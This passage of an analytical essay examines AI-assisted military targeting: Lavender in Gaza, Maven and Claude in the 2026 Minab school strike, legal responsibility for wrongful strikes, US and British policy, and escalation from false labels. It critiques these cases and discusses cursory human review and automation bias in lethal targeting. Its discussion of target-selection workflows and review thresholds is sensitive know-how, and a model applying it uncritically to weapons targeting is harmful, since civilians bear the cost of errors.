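But the figure applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. B. said that on days when officers ran out of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold, which adds people who resemble militants less. Suppose 90% of the first 20,000 people were militants, but only 70% of the next 17,000. The list would then contain 7,100 errors, or 19%, even though the original check was sound.

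The result of the check also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. +972 Magazine reports that they tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which ran Gaza's civil government as well as an armed wing. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some police officers and rescue workers as correctly identified.

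The check on the target's sex could catch a woman whom the program had marked by mistake. But according to B., the most common error came from phones that militants had given to a son, a brother or some other man, and the check could not catch these errors. The previous section's test for useful supervision only shows whether a check is better than none. This check still passes that test, because it would almost never reject a real militant and takes hardly any time.

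A shortage of time does not fully explain why the reviews were so short. B. reviewed dozens of people a day, and 60 reviews of 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. B. may have had other duties, but the army could presumably have found more time. A team of 100 analysts working eight hours a day could spend an hour on each of 37,000 people in about 46 days. Another source, who defended the practice, said that a junior militant was not worth the manpower.

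B. also preferred a statistical system to a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said that the machine "did it coldly". B., who had used such a system, was making Arkin's argument for calm machines. But a program's lack of anger gives little protection if angry people set its threshold, and B. described superiors shouting for more targets and officers lowering the threshold to supply them.

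Even a perfect classifier would not have prevented most of the alleged harm. The sources said officers used another program, "Where's Daddy?", to learn when a target had come home, then bombed the house with his family inside. Two of them said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF says it weighs the expected civilian harm separately for every strike.

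If each strike killed five civilians besides its target and one label in ten was wrong, a hundred strikes would kill 510 civilians, including the ten wrongly labelled people. With perfect labels, the army would carry out only the 90 correct strikes, which would still kill 450 civilians. Eliminating every labelling error would therefore prevent only about 12% of the civilian deaths. Experts whom +972 Magazine interviewed for a later article likewise put the responsibility on human decisions about how to use the systems.

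### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior American officials said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven worked with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

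American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars, a London group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026).

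The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, and American databases still listed it as military, although satellite pictures showed otherwise. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and that its play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The people who prepared the target list apparently never saw the warning, so they did not knowingly overrule it.

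*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises what officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review later told Bloomberg. The officials blamed old intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had cut the Central Command team that works to prevent civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody with that job reviewed the Minab site. With Maven's help, staff built and vetted target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some of them reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

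The newsletter's headline goes too far, because the Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI or anything else. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is "not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence for anything that should disqualify a target. This suggests that such a check was feasible, but it is not an admission of fault, since a company can improve a product after an accident it did not cause.

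Other accounts reject the focus on AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who attribute the error to people. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups the Minab strike with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

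These explanations are compatible. People left a wrong entry in a database, and others may then have trusted software to catch it, which would be automation bias. It is harder to say whether the school would have survived without Maven. A slower review might have found the mistake, but an analyst could have learned more from five minutes with a recent satellite picture than from three hours with the same database.

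The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its inquiry. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, and an official attributed the delay to years-old failures. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had still not released them by 20 September, although officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, according to Erfan. After the 2021 strike in Afghanistan, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

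### One target every 86 seconds

A rate of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. That interval does not measure how long people spent reviewing each target, because several teams can review different targets at once and can start weeks before the war.

| Teams working round the clock | Time per target if all review took place that day | Time per target if review was spread over 30 days |
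|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 43 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 7 hours |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 3 days |

The 20 seconds that B. described in Gaza is one person's estimate of the time actually spent on one target. For Iran, the only public information on timing is the officials' remark about minutes, which does not distinguish between finding a target and checking it.

Investigators could probably learn much more from Maven's own records. For each target, they would need to know when the software or an analyst first proposed it, who opened the file and for how long, and which pictures and documents each person looked at. Minab shows that the age of the newest picture matters as much as the time spent on review, because a target that was carefully prepared and reviewed for many hours in 2015 may now be a school.

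The rejection rate would help too. If a tenth of proposed targets are wrong and reviewers reject one in a hundred, they miss at least nine errors in ten, however long they take. Investigators seldom know the true error rate, but an armed force could test its reviewers by adding known schools and clinics to practice lists and counting how many they reject. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Rejection rates and test results would show whether they are right about a particular force.

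### Whether the tools make strikes more accurate

The IDF argues that these programs make human judgement better informed by giving analysts relevant, current intelligence they would otherwise struggle to find, and that this reduces errors and leaves more time for verification. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the IDF has also credited the Gospel with reducing civilian casualties. When the report was published, Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in about two months.

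The argument that AI gives analysts more time to check targets is sound as long as commanders don't use that time to produce more targets. Imagine an analyst who prepares ten targets in a ten-hour day, spending 50 minutes searching for each and 10 minutes checking it. Software cuts the search to 5 minutes. If the analyst still prepares ten targets, each can get 55 minutes of checking. If a commander wants 40, each gets 10 minutes, as before, and at the same error rate there will be four times as many wrong strikes. RUSI's analyst concluded that Israel's use of AI in Gaza had been more about speed than accuracy.

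Public measurements of accuracy are few and old. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Image recognition has improved since then. The figures also compare the software with people, while the military's claim is about people who use the software.

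*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined whether Maven's software affected civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces introduced it in December 2017. The investigation found that civilian harm increased and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. But the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes the software contributed to, so the increase may have had other causes.

Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria, during the American raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore an arm off a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. Even if he was telling the truth, the software had correctly detected a vehicle. The commander had to decide whether the people in it were hostile.

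## Responsibility for a wrong hostile label, and the rules on human judgement

When a wrong hostile label gets someone killed, the family will want to know who must answer for it. Suppose a navy is fighting militants who attack with boats full of explosives. One of its patrol boats carries a gun whose software labels contacts and fires at those it labels hostile unless a sailor presses a stop button. One night the software labels an open fishing boat hostile. The sailor on watch has 40 seconds to stop the gun, sees nothing that contradicts the label and does not press the button. The gun sinks the boat and kills four fishermen.

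The sailor, the commander who sent out the patrol boat, the company that wrote the software, the official who approved it and the state all had a part in these deaths. The law treats each differently, and the families could easily get nothing from any of them.

### The sailor and the commander

The most serious charge would be a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a crime only if it is intentional. The sailor thought the fishermen were militants, and the statute excuses a mistake of fact that removes the intent. On most readings, it excuses even a careless mistake.

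Some courts have set a lower standard. In the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić (2003), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so the outcome would depend on what the sailor knew. A sailor who let the gun fire after hearing that only one hostile label in 1,300 was correct would surely be reckless, but one whose instructors had taught that the system was nearly always right would have made an honest error. This gives navies a bad incentive to tell sailors less about the software's mistakes, because doing so can shield them from prosecution.

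National military law often punishes negligence as well. An American court-martial can convict a service member of negligent homicide or dereliction of duty. But the prosecutor would have to show that a reasonable sailor would have pressed the button, which is hard when the sailor had 40 seconds and no evidence except the label. It would be harder still if the navy had trained its crews to trust the system without question, as the US Army trained Patriot crews before 2003.

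The doctrine of command responsibility, which many people would turn to next, fits this case badly. It makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The sailor has probably committed no crime and software cannot commit one, so there is no crime for which the commander could be liable.

The commander's own decisions are a better basis for a charge. The laws of war require people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A commander who set the gun to automatic in a fishing ground, knowing how often it mislabelled harmless boats, may have broken that duty whatever the sailor did. But breaking it is not automatically a crime, and a prosecutor would again have to prove intent or, in some courts, recklessness.

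It is also unclear what a careful commander should do. An article on command responsibility and algorithmic targeting on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, ends with five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet include any. Without agreed procedures, a court has little to measure a commander's conduct against. A navy can still end a commander's career without a criminal conviction, as the US Navy did with the captain of the Stark.

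### The company and the official

In many countries, a product liability claim doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. The injured person has to show only that a product was defective and caused the harm. But a program that learns from examples always makes some errors, so one wrong label doesn't prove a defect. The families would probably have to show that a better design or better testing was feasible.

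Military suppliers also have defences that other companies lack. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any danger that it knew about and the government did not. A company might lose this defence if it reported a perfect score from a test that it knew was full of near-copies of the training data.

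Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and several companies that had worked on Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The judges reasoned that armed forces in combat owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they fire at, and that allowing claims against the manufacturers would impose that duty indirectly. The fishermen's families would face the same obstacle in an American court.

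The official who approved the software may have known more about its error rate than anyone at sea. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires states to check whether using a new weapon would break international law. But this duty falls on the state, not the official, and careless approval is not in itself an international crime. The approval may not have been careless either. If the software kills fewer innocent people than crews did without it, the official made a good decision even though the four fishermen died.

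### The state

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, whatever the individuals intended. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, the fishermen's government would have to show that the conduct was the navy's and that it breached an international obligation, but it wouldn't need to identify a guilty person. Showing that the conduct was the navy's would be easy, because the navy chose to use the gun and its software.

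Showing a breach is harder. If the crew took every feasible precaution and reasonably believed that the fishermen were militants, many lawyers would conclude that the navy broke no rule of war and so owes no reparation. Outside an armed conflict, the rules on killing are stricter, so the fishermen's government would have a stronger case. It would still need a court with jurisdiction, which international courts generally have only if the accused state has consented.

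The case of the Enrica Lexie, from which Italian marines shot and killed two fishermen in 2012, gives some idea of what the families could expect. An arbitral tribunal ruled in 2020 that the marines had immunity from prosecution in India, but that Italy must compensate India. Italy paid 100 million rupees (about $1.4 million) in 2021. A judge in Rome closed the Italian criminal case the following year, and nobody went to prison for the shooting after a trial, even though people had made every judgement behind it.

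### The responsibility gap

The obstacles discussed so far are legal, and a legislature could remove them. Some philosophers think that nobody would deserve the blame even under better laws.

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. With an ordinary machine, the maker or the operator can usually do both. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own behaviour, so at some point neither can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

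In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer that the machine might attack the wrong target, or if they built it to make choices that they could not foresee.
3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chooses its own targets.
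4. The machine cannot be responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Therefore it is wrong to use such a machine in war.

Zampaglione and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that complex systems can behave in ways that nobody programmed and nobody can readily explain. Such behaviour could corrupt the goals of software that helps run a battle, which might lead to unreliable intelligence or badly aimed weapons, with no obvious person to blame.

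The usual reply is that people can foresee a kind of error without foreseeing each instance of it. A commander who knows that software flags 12% of harmless motorboats can be quite sure that it will flag some harmless boat within a week, even though nobody could have known that the gun would fire at these four fishermen on this night. Connecting that software to a gun is a human decision with a predictable result, like driving fast through a village every day.

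This reply works well against step 3 as long as the error rate is known, and against much of Matthias's argument, because even a machine that keeps learning can drift in a predictable direction. Biswas and Nene's system retrains only after missed attacks, so its hostility scores would tend to rise, and an engineer could work that out before anyone installed it.

The reply is weaker when the system fails in a way that no test revealed, because if the navy tested the gun honestly for years, there may be nobody to blame. There may also be nobody to blame for an accident caused by a burst tyre or a sailor's first epileptic fit, but people don't usually conclude that driving or sailing is wrong. Sparrow's first premise seems too strong if it requires someone to be to blame for every accident. It is more plausible if it only rules out designing a system so that it is hard to find who is to blame.

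Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that blame can be shared along the chain of command, since civilian and military leaders set the conditions in which a machine acts. That seems fairer than blaming one person, though each share can become so small that nobody feels it. Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even if nobody was at fault. Her scheme would help the fishermen's families most. It would also give the navy a financial reason to reduce its false alarms, although a rich navy might treat the payments as a running cost.

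Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, also wants rules that reach beyond individual intent. He describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in Ukraine two years earlier, after AI had identified the targets. The example supports him less than it might seem to, because intent is much easier to find here than in the sailor who trusted a label. The drones' maker said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Someone who launches a weapon believing this intends to kill whoever is there, and if a farmer is among them, a court would have little trouble finding at least recklessness.

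### A supervisor who takes the blame

Giving a sailor a stop button may not close the gap in responsibility. The sailor could then have prevented the deaths, but might also take blame that belongs to the technology's makers. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, warned of this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. She studied the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, people put much of the blame on the operators, although confusing controls or automation had helped to mislead them.

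Zampaglione and Castro describe an opposite effect, a "moral buffer" that makes people feel less responsible because a machine stands between them and the act. Both effects could occur in the same incident if the sailor feels that the gun made the decision but the navy's report attributes it to the sailor.

A fair way to tell deserved blame from scapegoating is to ask whether another competent person with the same information, training and time would have acted differently. By this test, the Patriot crews of 2003 mostly do not deserve blame, given their training. The captain of the Gettysburg is a harder case, because investigators thought the crew had enough information to justify holding fire despite the ship's faulty equipment.

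The sailor with 40 seconds is in a position much closer to that of the Patriot crews. If the navy wants that sailor to be responsible, it has to provide a second source of evidence and enough time to look at it. Otherwise, the stop button mainly lets investigators name the sailor as the person responsible.

### What a human decision secured in 1988

Requiring a human decision does not guarantee accountability, though people often insist on one for that reason. On the Vincennes, a person decided to fire, and investigators knew his name, his reasons and almost the exact second of the launch. Yet nobody suffered lasting discipline, because Fogarty found no culpable conduct by Navy personnel and the Secretary of Defense agreed to withdraw the only letter of censure.

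In 1996 the United States settled a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. It agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died, or about $250,000 per victim, without admitting legal liability. Critics expect autonomous weapons to produce this same outcome, in which a government pays and no individual is found guilty, but in this case a person made the decision.

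Because a person made the decision, investigators could ask Rogers why he fired, and the public could argue about his answers for decades. Engineers couldn't rerun his decision, but they can rerun a machine's if the navy keeps the sensor data and the exact version of the software. By changing one input at a time, they can find out which one produced the hostile label. But the rerun won't show who should have noticed the fault beforehand.

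Armed forces can largely choose whether to hold anyone responsible for a mistake, whether a person or a machine made it. The US Navy punished the captain of the Stark for waiting and decorated the captain of the Vincennes. The Pentagon has been slow to publish anything about Minab, where people approved the strike.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It requires designers of weapons with autonomous functions to let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

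The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve every shot, though many people, including some generals, believe it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, corrected this mistake when the 2012 version was in force. That version neither banned autonomous weapons nor contained the phrase "human in the loop", and the 2023 version doesn't contain the phrase either.

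Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated. This includes weapons an operator can override, such as the gun on the patrol boat. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected, though it may find, identify and prioritise targets itself. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces may use them. The table applies these rules to the fishing boat.

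| What the software does | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A separate surveillance system labels the boat, and a warship's crew acts on the label | Probably not a weapon system, so the directive does not apply | No |
| The gun's software labels the boat, and a sailor selects it as a target | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| The gun fires unless a sailor stops it, to defend a crewed vessel against a very fast or massed attack | Supervised autonomous weapon, exempt | No |
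| The gun fires unless a sailor stops it, on a general patrol against hostile boats | Supervised autonomous weapon | Yes |
| The gun fires and nobody can stop it | Autonomous weapon | Yes |

The third and fourth rows could describe the same gun with the same software, intended for different uses. The exemption covers local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which fits sea-skimming missiles much better than a motorboat twenty minutes away. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds a similar oddity in the second row, where some weapons can select targets themselves and count as semi-autonomous only because policy forbids it.

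The exemption is also unclear about targets with people aboard. In 2012 the Department of Defense let supervised weapons select targets for local defence "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version instead limits the exemption to "materiel targets", meaning equipment. Neither wording makes it obvious how to classify a boat with four people in it, since a gun aimed at the hull also kills the crew.

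The directive gives much less attention to labelling than to firing. When the labelling software is part of a weapon, it must pass realistic tests against enemies who try to fool it, and trained operators must be able to understand its display. These are good requirements, and better IFF warnings on the Gettysburg would have served their purpose. But no senior official has to review software that only labels targets for a person, and a stand-alone surveillance program can fall entirely outside the directive, even if a crew opens fire on its advice a minute later.

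The directive also does not specify how many errors are acceptable. Designers must reduce the probability of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", though this does not mean avoiding risk by never engaging anything. Somebody therefore has to decide how many mistaken attacks on people such as fishermen are acceptable, and the public cannot find out what number they chose. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* deals with notifying Congress of such waivers.

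### Attempts to change the directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can check.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the hurry in a letter to the defense secretary (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if the new version shortened testing or restricted the ability of commanders and operators to use their judgement. DefenseScoop (2026), which obtained the letter, reports that the Pentagon discloses little about its use of the existing review. This secrecy makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, because a victim's family can't challenge an approval if nobody will confirm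 that it happened.

The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon revise the directive to cover an earlier step, mission planning, out of concern about AI that generates target lists, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues that the software linking detection to attack should itself count as a weapon system. On that view, a program that labels boats would come under the directive even if the gun were on another ship.

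The Senate's proposal focuses on the last step, the use of lethal force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over it. The provision would matter most for guns that fire by themselves, and less for a sailor who approves whatever the software labels hostile. Price (2026), in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*, reports that Congress was still considering safeguards in late October, while the defense secretary was announcing measures to bring in drones and AI faster.

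### British policy and the Red Cross proposals

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), Britain's Ministry of Defence instead requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can be real-time supervision or setting the limits within which the weapon operates. A gun that nobody watches could therefore comply if an officer had chosen its area, hours and threshold carefully enough.

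The ministry's internal rules on dependable AI, JSP 936 (2024), apply to AI throughout defence, not only in weapons, so they would cover a program that labels boats for a sailor to check. But they govern how the ministry manages risk, and give the family of a dead fisherman no right to sue.

British plans point towards more automation. The government's *Strategic Defence Review* (2025) promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons, so that one unit could detect a target and another attack it. In such a network, the person who fires may be far from the sensor that produced the label. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the plans over human control and the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. A ministry that doesn't count the harmless people it kills can't know its false-alarm rate, and without that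 rate it is hard to show that anyone should have foreseen an error.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed new treaty rules on autonomous weapons in 2021. The rules would ban those that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict or explain. They would restrict the rest by, for example, allowing them to attack only objects that are military by nature, limiting the area and duration of their use, and keeping them away from civilians. A person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

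These proposals separate the easy cases from the hard ones fairly well. Under them, a ship in the open sea could keep an automatic gun against missiles, which are military by nature and carry no people. The gun on the patrol boat would almost certainly be illegal, because small boats are not military by nature and a fishing ground is full of civilians. But the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force without human intervention, so the proposed bans do not apply if the software only labels the boat and a hurried sailor fires. For software that advises commanders, the Red Cross separately asks that people keep making the legal judgements.

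### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. Halfway through the conference, 98 states were in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish a treaty within a year.

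However, all 128 parties have to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. The talks ran through the last night and broke down shortly before five in the morning on 21 November. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) writes that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and also holds the United States responsible. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. Ziegler (2026), a law professor, likewise reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

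So no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, and the general laws of war apply to the attack on the fishing boat as they would to any other. Even a successful conference might not have helped in a case where the software only labels, because the experts' draft described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and also engage it without human intervention. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did over anti-personnel mines in 1997, but it would bind only the states that joined.

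### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The company that supplies the software can also influence how armed forces use it by writing limits into the contract. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, went to court after a dispute over such limits.

According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon had decided that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today calls unprecedented coercive actions. It designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government considers a danger to its systems.

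Both sides had a reasonable point. A company that knows its model's weaknesses may be the first to see that the model shouldn't control a gun. But voters can't remove a company's managers, and a commander doesn't want to discover during a battle that a supplier disapproves of the operation. The limits were also narrower than the publicity suggested, because a safeguard against fully autonomous weapons does not stop a model from helping people choose targets. Claude was doing this with Maven in Iran at about the same time.

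Courts reached different results on two designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October the company requested a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Both cases concerned how the government may treat a supplier, and neither decided whether a machine should judge hostility.

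The June memorandum has a similar effect to the appeals ruling. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system on which American forces depend. This protects a crew from a supplier that might switch off its defences. It also weakens the case for blaming the supplier, because a company that can neither restrict how a navy uses its software nor turn it off has little control over what happens at sea. The White House makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting privacy and civil liberties when they use AI, but the memorandum does not assign responsibility for firing on the wrong boat.

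## How a false hostile label can lead to wider conflict

The government of the four dead fishermen may act before a court rules. If it has warships nearby, their captains now know that the patrol boat fires on harmless boats, and they may shoot first the next time it approaches. A false hostile label can lead to the deaths of people who were nowhere near the original contact.

### How a false label spreads

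Suppose a destroyer's software mistakenly labels a foreign patrol aircraft hostile. The ship shares the label over its data link, and a red symbol appears on the screens of three other ships. Their commander raises the alert level. An hour later, a helicopter with a broken transponder approaches one of the ships, and a crew that expects an attack shoots it down. The helicopter's country responds by firing on the fleet.

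A data link between ships can make a label look better supported than it is. Suppose the odds that an aircraft is hostile are 1 to 1,000, and the software is ten times as likely to label an attacker hostile as it is to label a harmless aircraft hostile. After one hostile label, the odds are 1 to 100. A commander who sees the same label from three ships and treats them as independent judgements would multiply the original odds by ten three times and conclude that they are even. But if two of the ships copied the label from the first, the odds are still 1 to 100. Showing which ship and sensor a label came from would help prevent this mistake.

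The higher alert level then makes the next false label more likely. If each false label leads to *r* others on average, the total, including the first, is 1 + *r* + *r*² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. An *r* of 0.5 gives two false labels in all, and 0.9 gives ten. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and false labels keep accumulating until somebody intervenes. Nobody seems to have measured *r* for a real fleet, but the formula shows why partial checks can help a lot. If *r* is 1.2 and people catch half of the false labels before they do any damage, *r* falls to 0.6 and the total to 2.5.

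People have far more time to intervene at some steps than at others, as real incidents show.

| Step | What a person can do | Time in a real case |
|---|---|---|
| A false report reaches the captain | Check it against the raw data | 3 minutes 40 seconds (USS Vincennes, 1988) |
| Commanders raise the alert level | Close the airspace, restrict who may fire | Over 4 hours (Iran, 2020) |
| A crew takes the next contact for an attacker | Hold fire | 43 seconds (Iran, 2020) |
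| The other government decides how to respond | Ask for an explanation, wait | About a day (United States, 2019) |

In 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, which it said had entered its airspace. President Trump prepared a retaliatory strike but called it off, by his own account ten minutes before it was due. If a country's weapons automatically return fire, it loses this opportunity to stop, which is the last and longest one it has.

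### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

At about two in the morning on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It was retaliating for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and it expected the Americans to hit back. A little over four hours later, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which had just left Tehran's main airport, killing all 176 people aboard.

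The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) is the most detailed public account, although only Iran has full access to the evidence and witnesses. It quotes an Iranian general, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, as saying that the air-defence network detected incoming cruise missiles several times that night and warned every unit. The expected American counterstrike never came, so if Hajizadeh was telling the truth, the network was sending false labels for hours to crews whose fingers, in his words, "were hovering over buttons to fire".

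The crew had probably also set the unit's direction indicator wrong by 105 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport in the southeast seemed to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. At 06:13:56 the operator apparently took it for a cruise missile. Iran says that he tried to report it 23 seconds later, but that the message never reached his coordination centre. He fired 20 seconds after that, and again half a minute later.

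This is good evidence for Biswas and Nene's premise about people under stress. But a program fed by the same misaligned equipment would also have got the aircraft's direction wrong. It might have judged the speed and climb better, since experts the Canadian team consulted said the misalignment should not have affected those. A list of departures could have helped it further. Iran says that 19 minutes before the launch, the military cleared the flight to start its engines, but the Canadian team could not find out whether that information ever reached the unit.

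Iran also says the operator needed approval and fired without it. A machine could have enforced that rule by locking the launcher until the centre answered, which is nearly the opposite of what Biswas and Nene propose. The lock would have saved Flight 752, but it would also have left the unit defenceless in a real attack that cut communications.

Unlike the operator, who had seconds to act, his commanders had hours, yet they put missile units on the highest alert beside an international airport and left the airspace open. Nine airliners took off before Flight 752 that morning, eight of them after Iran's strike, and the Canadian team thought the operator's superiors should have noticed from those flights that his bearings were wrong. Iran replies that the misalignment began with a short move at 04:54 and that the unit was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 departed. The Canadian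 team found this hard to believe of a force expecting an attack.

The shootdown did not widen the conflict. The victims were from Iran or from countries that were not fighting it, so nobody had an obvious reason to respond with force. The case shows how a military alert can lead to a false engagement, but not how that can start a war.

### Stanislav Petrov

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch in the United States, and then several more. Relations with Washington were already very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner just three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*.

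Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was the duty officer at the satellites' command centre. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but that the satellite's visual picture did not confirm a launch. Petrov had less than five minutes to decide, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, and he reported that the alarm was false. He later said he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure, the Sun Journal reported. Investigators blamed the software, which had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

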